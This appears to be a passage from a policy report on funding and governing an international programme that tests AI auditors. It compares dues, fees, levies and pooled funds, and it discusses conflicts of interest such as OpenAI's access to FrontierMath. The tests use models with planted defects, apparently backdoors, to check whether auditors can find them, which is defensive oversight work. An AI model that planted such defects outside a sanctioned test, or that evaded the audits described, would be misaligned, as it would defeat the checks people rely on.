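The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want the AI companies they assess to let them back in. In the same report, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compared this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that sold bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

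Auditors taking the test would be in the same position as the bond sellers. If several organisers offered certificates and depended on fees, auditors could go to whichever had the easiest test, and an organiser that failed too many candidates would lose business. An agreement can prevent this by recognising only one organiser, or by assigning candidates to organisers at random.

Siegel Singh and Nicholas Garcia develop the idea of neutral assignment in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). Their clearinghouse would be a US federal body that accredits auditing firms against minimum benchmarks. AI companies that opted in would pay it a fee, and the clearinghouse, not the company, would decide which auditor examined each model. The fees would also support new auditing firms, so that developers had more than a few to work with.

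A score on test models with planted defects could serve as one of the benchmarks. The opt-in fee is a weaker basis for an international scheme, because a developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can stop paying unless it would lose something valuable, such as permission to sell to the government. Garcia and Siegel Singh worry about growing partisan influence on federal agencies, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the work under government oversight. China would have further reasons to doubt a clearinghouse accountable to the US government.

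A funder can also get access to the answers, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed to test AI models. OpenAI funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, although the benchmark would measure OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking score, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI said OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI to check the company's results.

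Outsiders could not confirm that OpenAI had kept the promise, and the scores lost some credibility as a result, although nobody has shown that OpenAI broke it. A government that pays for auditor tests and also enters its own auditors would be in much the same position. The contract should therefore be public before construction starts and should give the payer no access to the models or the key until scoring is over. The unscored reserve should come from people who don't report to the payer.

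### Ways to raise the money

Assessed contributions are dues that member states must pay according to an agreed scale. The OPCW uses the United Nations scale, adjusted for its own membership. Under the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%, while the poorest countries pay 0.001%. Dues give a secretariat a fairly predictable income and let small states take part for very little money. The largest contributors gain the most influence, because they can threaten to pay late or not at all. If the United States withheld its 22% of a $30 million budget, the organiser would lose $6.6 million, enough to employ 14 people. A reserve equal to one year's budget would give the organiser time to resist such pressure.

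Builders can instead contribute work in kind, as the volunteer laboratories do for the OPCW. This keeps the shared budget small, and governments may find it easier to assign engineers they already employ than to send money abroad. But a state that does the work itself also controls its quality, and could meet its obligation with careless clean controls or defects that are very easy to find. Spending is a poor measure of quality, particularly as salaries differ between countries, so only models that pass the agreed checks should count toward a state's contribution.

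TrojAI, the American programme that Reese and colleagues describe, had simpler public funding because one government paid for everything. This can work well inside one country, but in an agreement between rivals, the state that pays could shape the test, and the other would probably reject the scores.

If candidate auditors paid for the test models through fees, the organiser's income would depend on how many teams entered. With 20 teams, the $30 million budget would require a fee of $1.5 million each. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, according to CNBC, so a fee that size would have used up more than a tenth of them. METR has since raised commitments of about $71 million, but most countries have no evaluator with that much money. High fees would limit certification to auditors backed by rich governments or companies. They would also give the candidates collective influence,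 since the organiser could not afford to lose many of them after a hard test. Charging the fee in advance, with no refund for failure, would remove some of this pressure, but the organiser would still need to attract candidates to the next round.

A levy on AI developers would shift the cost to the companies whose products create the need for auditors. The PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies, gets most of its money from a similar levy. For 2026, the SEC (2026) approved a levy of $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers pay the rest. Companies cannot withhold payment over an inspection they dislike.

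A levy instead gives influence to the authorities that control it. The SEC cut the PCAOB's levy by 18.4% for 2026, its budget by 9.4% and its chair's pay by 52%, and described this as fiscal discipline. The year before, Congress had considered a bill that would have ended the PCAOB's funding and given its duties to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian struck out the provision, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Survives And Continues To Share Guidance With Audit Committees*. Companies that want weaker oversight can lobby the same authorities. A levy for an international scheme would be exposed to such pressure in two countries, because the US and Chinese governments would each have to collect it and could each cut it off.

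A pooled fund combines money from several sources and puts a board between the payers and the people who do the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that leading AI companies each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The fund would also need a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and builders under pressure from a government would need one as well.

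By this formula, one company with $60 billion of such spending would contribute $30 million, enough for the whole example budget. Agreeing on who appoints the board would be harder than finding the money, because the appointer would gain influence. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by American AI companies, convene the first members. That may suit audits of those companies' models for Western regulators, but China would want an equal say in the appointments, and third states would want some seats.

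At least one likely payer, Anthropic, supports the idea. It pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluators who will work inside Anthropic, but said in a blog post quoted by CNBC that long-term funding should come from "pooled or government sources". METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the report about the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator with enough money from elsewhere can refuse a company's payment, but it still needs the company's permission to look inside.

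### Splitting $30 million

Each state's bill depends heavily on the method of payment. The figures in the table are for a budget raised entirely by a single method. In the row with 20 teams, four are American, four are Chinese and twelve are from elsewhere.

| Method | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scale, all 193 members | $6.6 million | $6.0 million | $17.4 million |
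| UN scale, the two powers only | $15.7 million | $14.3 million | none |
| Equal shares, all 193 members | $0.16 million | $0.16 million | $29.7 million |
| Equal shares, the two powers only | $15 million | $15 million | none |
| Fees, 20 teams | $6 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Fees, two teams from each power | $15 million | $15 million | none |

If all UN members join and pay according to the UN scale, countries other than the United States and China will pay 58% of the bill for a test that mainly concerns American and Chinese models. They may still consider this worthwhile if they get seats on the governing board and a chance to certify their own auditors. Splitting the bill equally among 193 states would be hard to defend, because a country that pays $300 under the UN scale would owe about $155,000.

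When only the two powers pay, all three methods produce nearly the same split, so the powers would do better to argue about control than about percentages. A gap of $1.4 million matters little to either government, but the one that pays more might use its larger share to claim the final decision on the pass mark.

### Matching the payment to the builder

A secretariat has to keep its engineers between rounds, so assessed contributions suit its fixed costs best. It should ask for several years' contributions at a time, so that a government cannot cut its share in response to one bad result. Candidates could pay a fee that covers only the extra computing for their team, about $730,000 in the example, with a discount for poorer countries. This would discourage casual entries without making the secretariat dependent on fees. Some states might fund their dues with a levy on their own AI companies,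 but the state should make the payment, so that no company becomes a donor.

Two states that build the models as a joint team would split the cost equally, because they control the team equally. Each state would pay its own engineers and guards, and each would put half the cost of the site and the referee into a common account before work began. Matching the two sides' engineers by number and experience would be simplest, because the same spending on salaries would buy different amounts of work in the two countries. Third states could pay a small part of the referee's cost, which would give them grounds to inspect the models afterwards. Inspection matters more in this arrangement because third states have no engineers on the team.

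Under reciprocal testing, each state can pay for the models it builds, so no money needs to pass between the rivals except for shared services. Each might recover the cost from its own AI companies, which would benefit from carefully built clean controls. A state may spend too little on a test that benefits its rival, so the agreement should require builders to replace, at their own expense, any models that fail the checks. The referee, the independent checkers and the reference auditors must not depend on either side, so the safest way to pay them would be a pooled fund with contributions from both powers and several third states. Both powers should pay in before they hand over their models, because a government that has seen its auditors' scores may no longer want to pay the referee.
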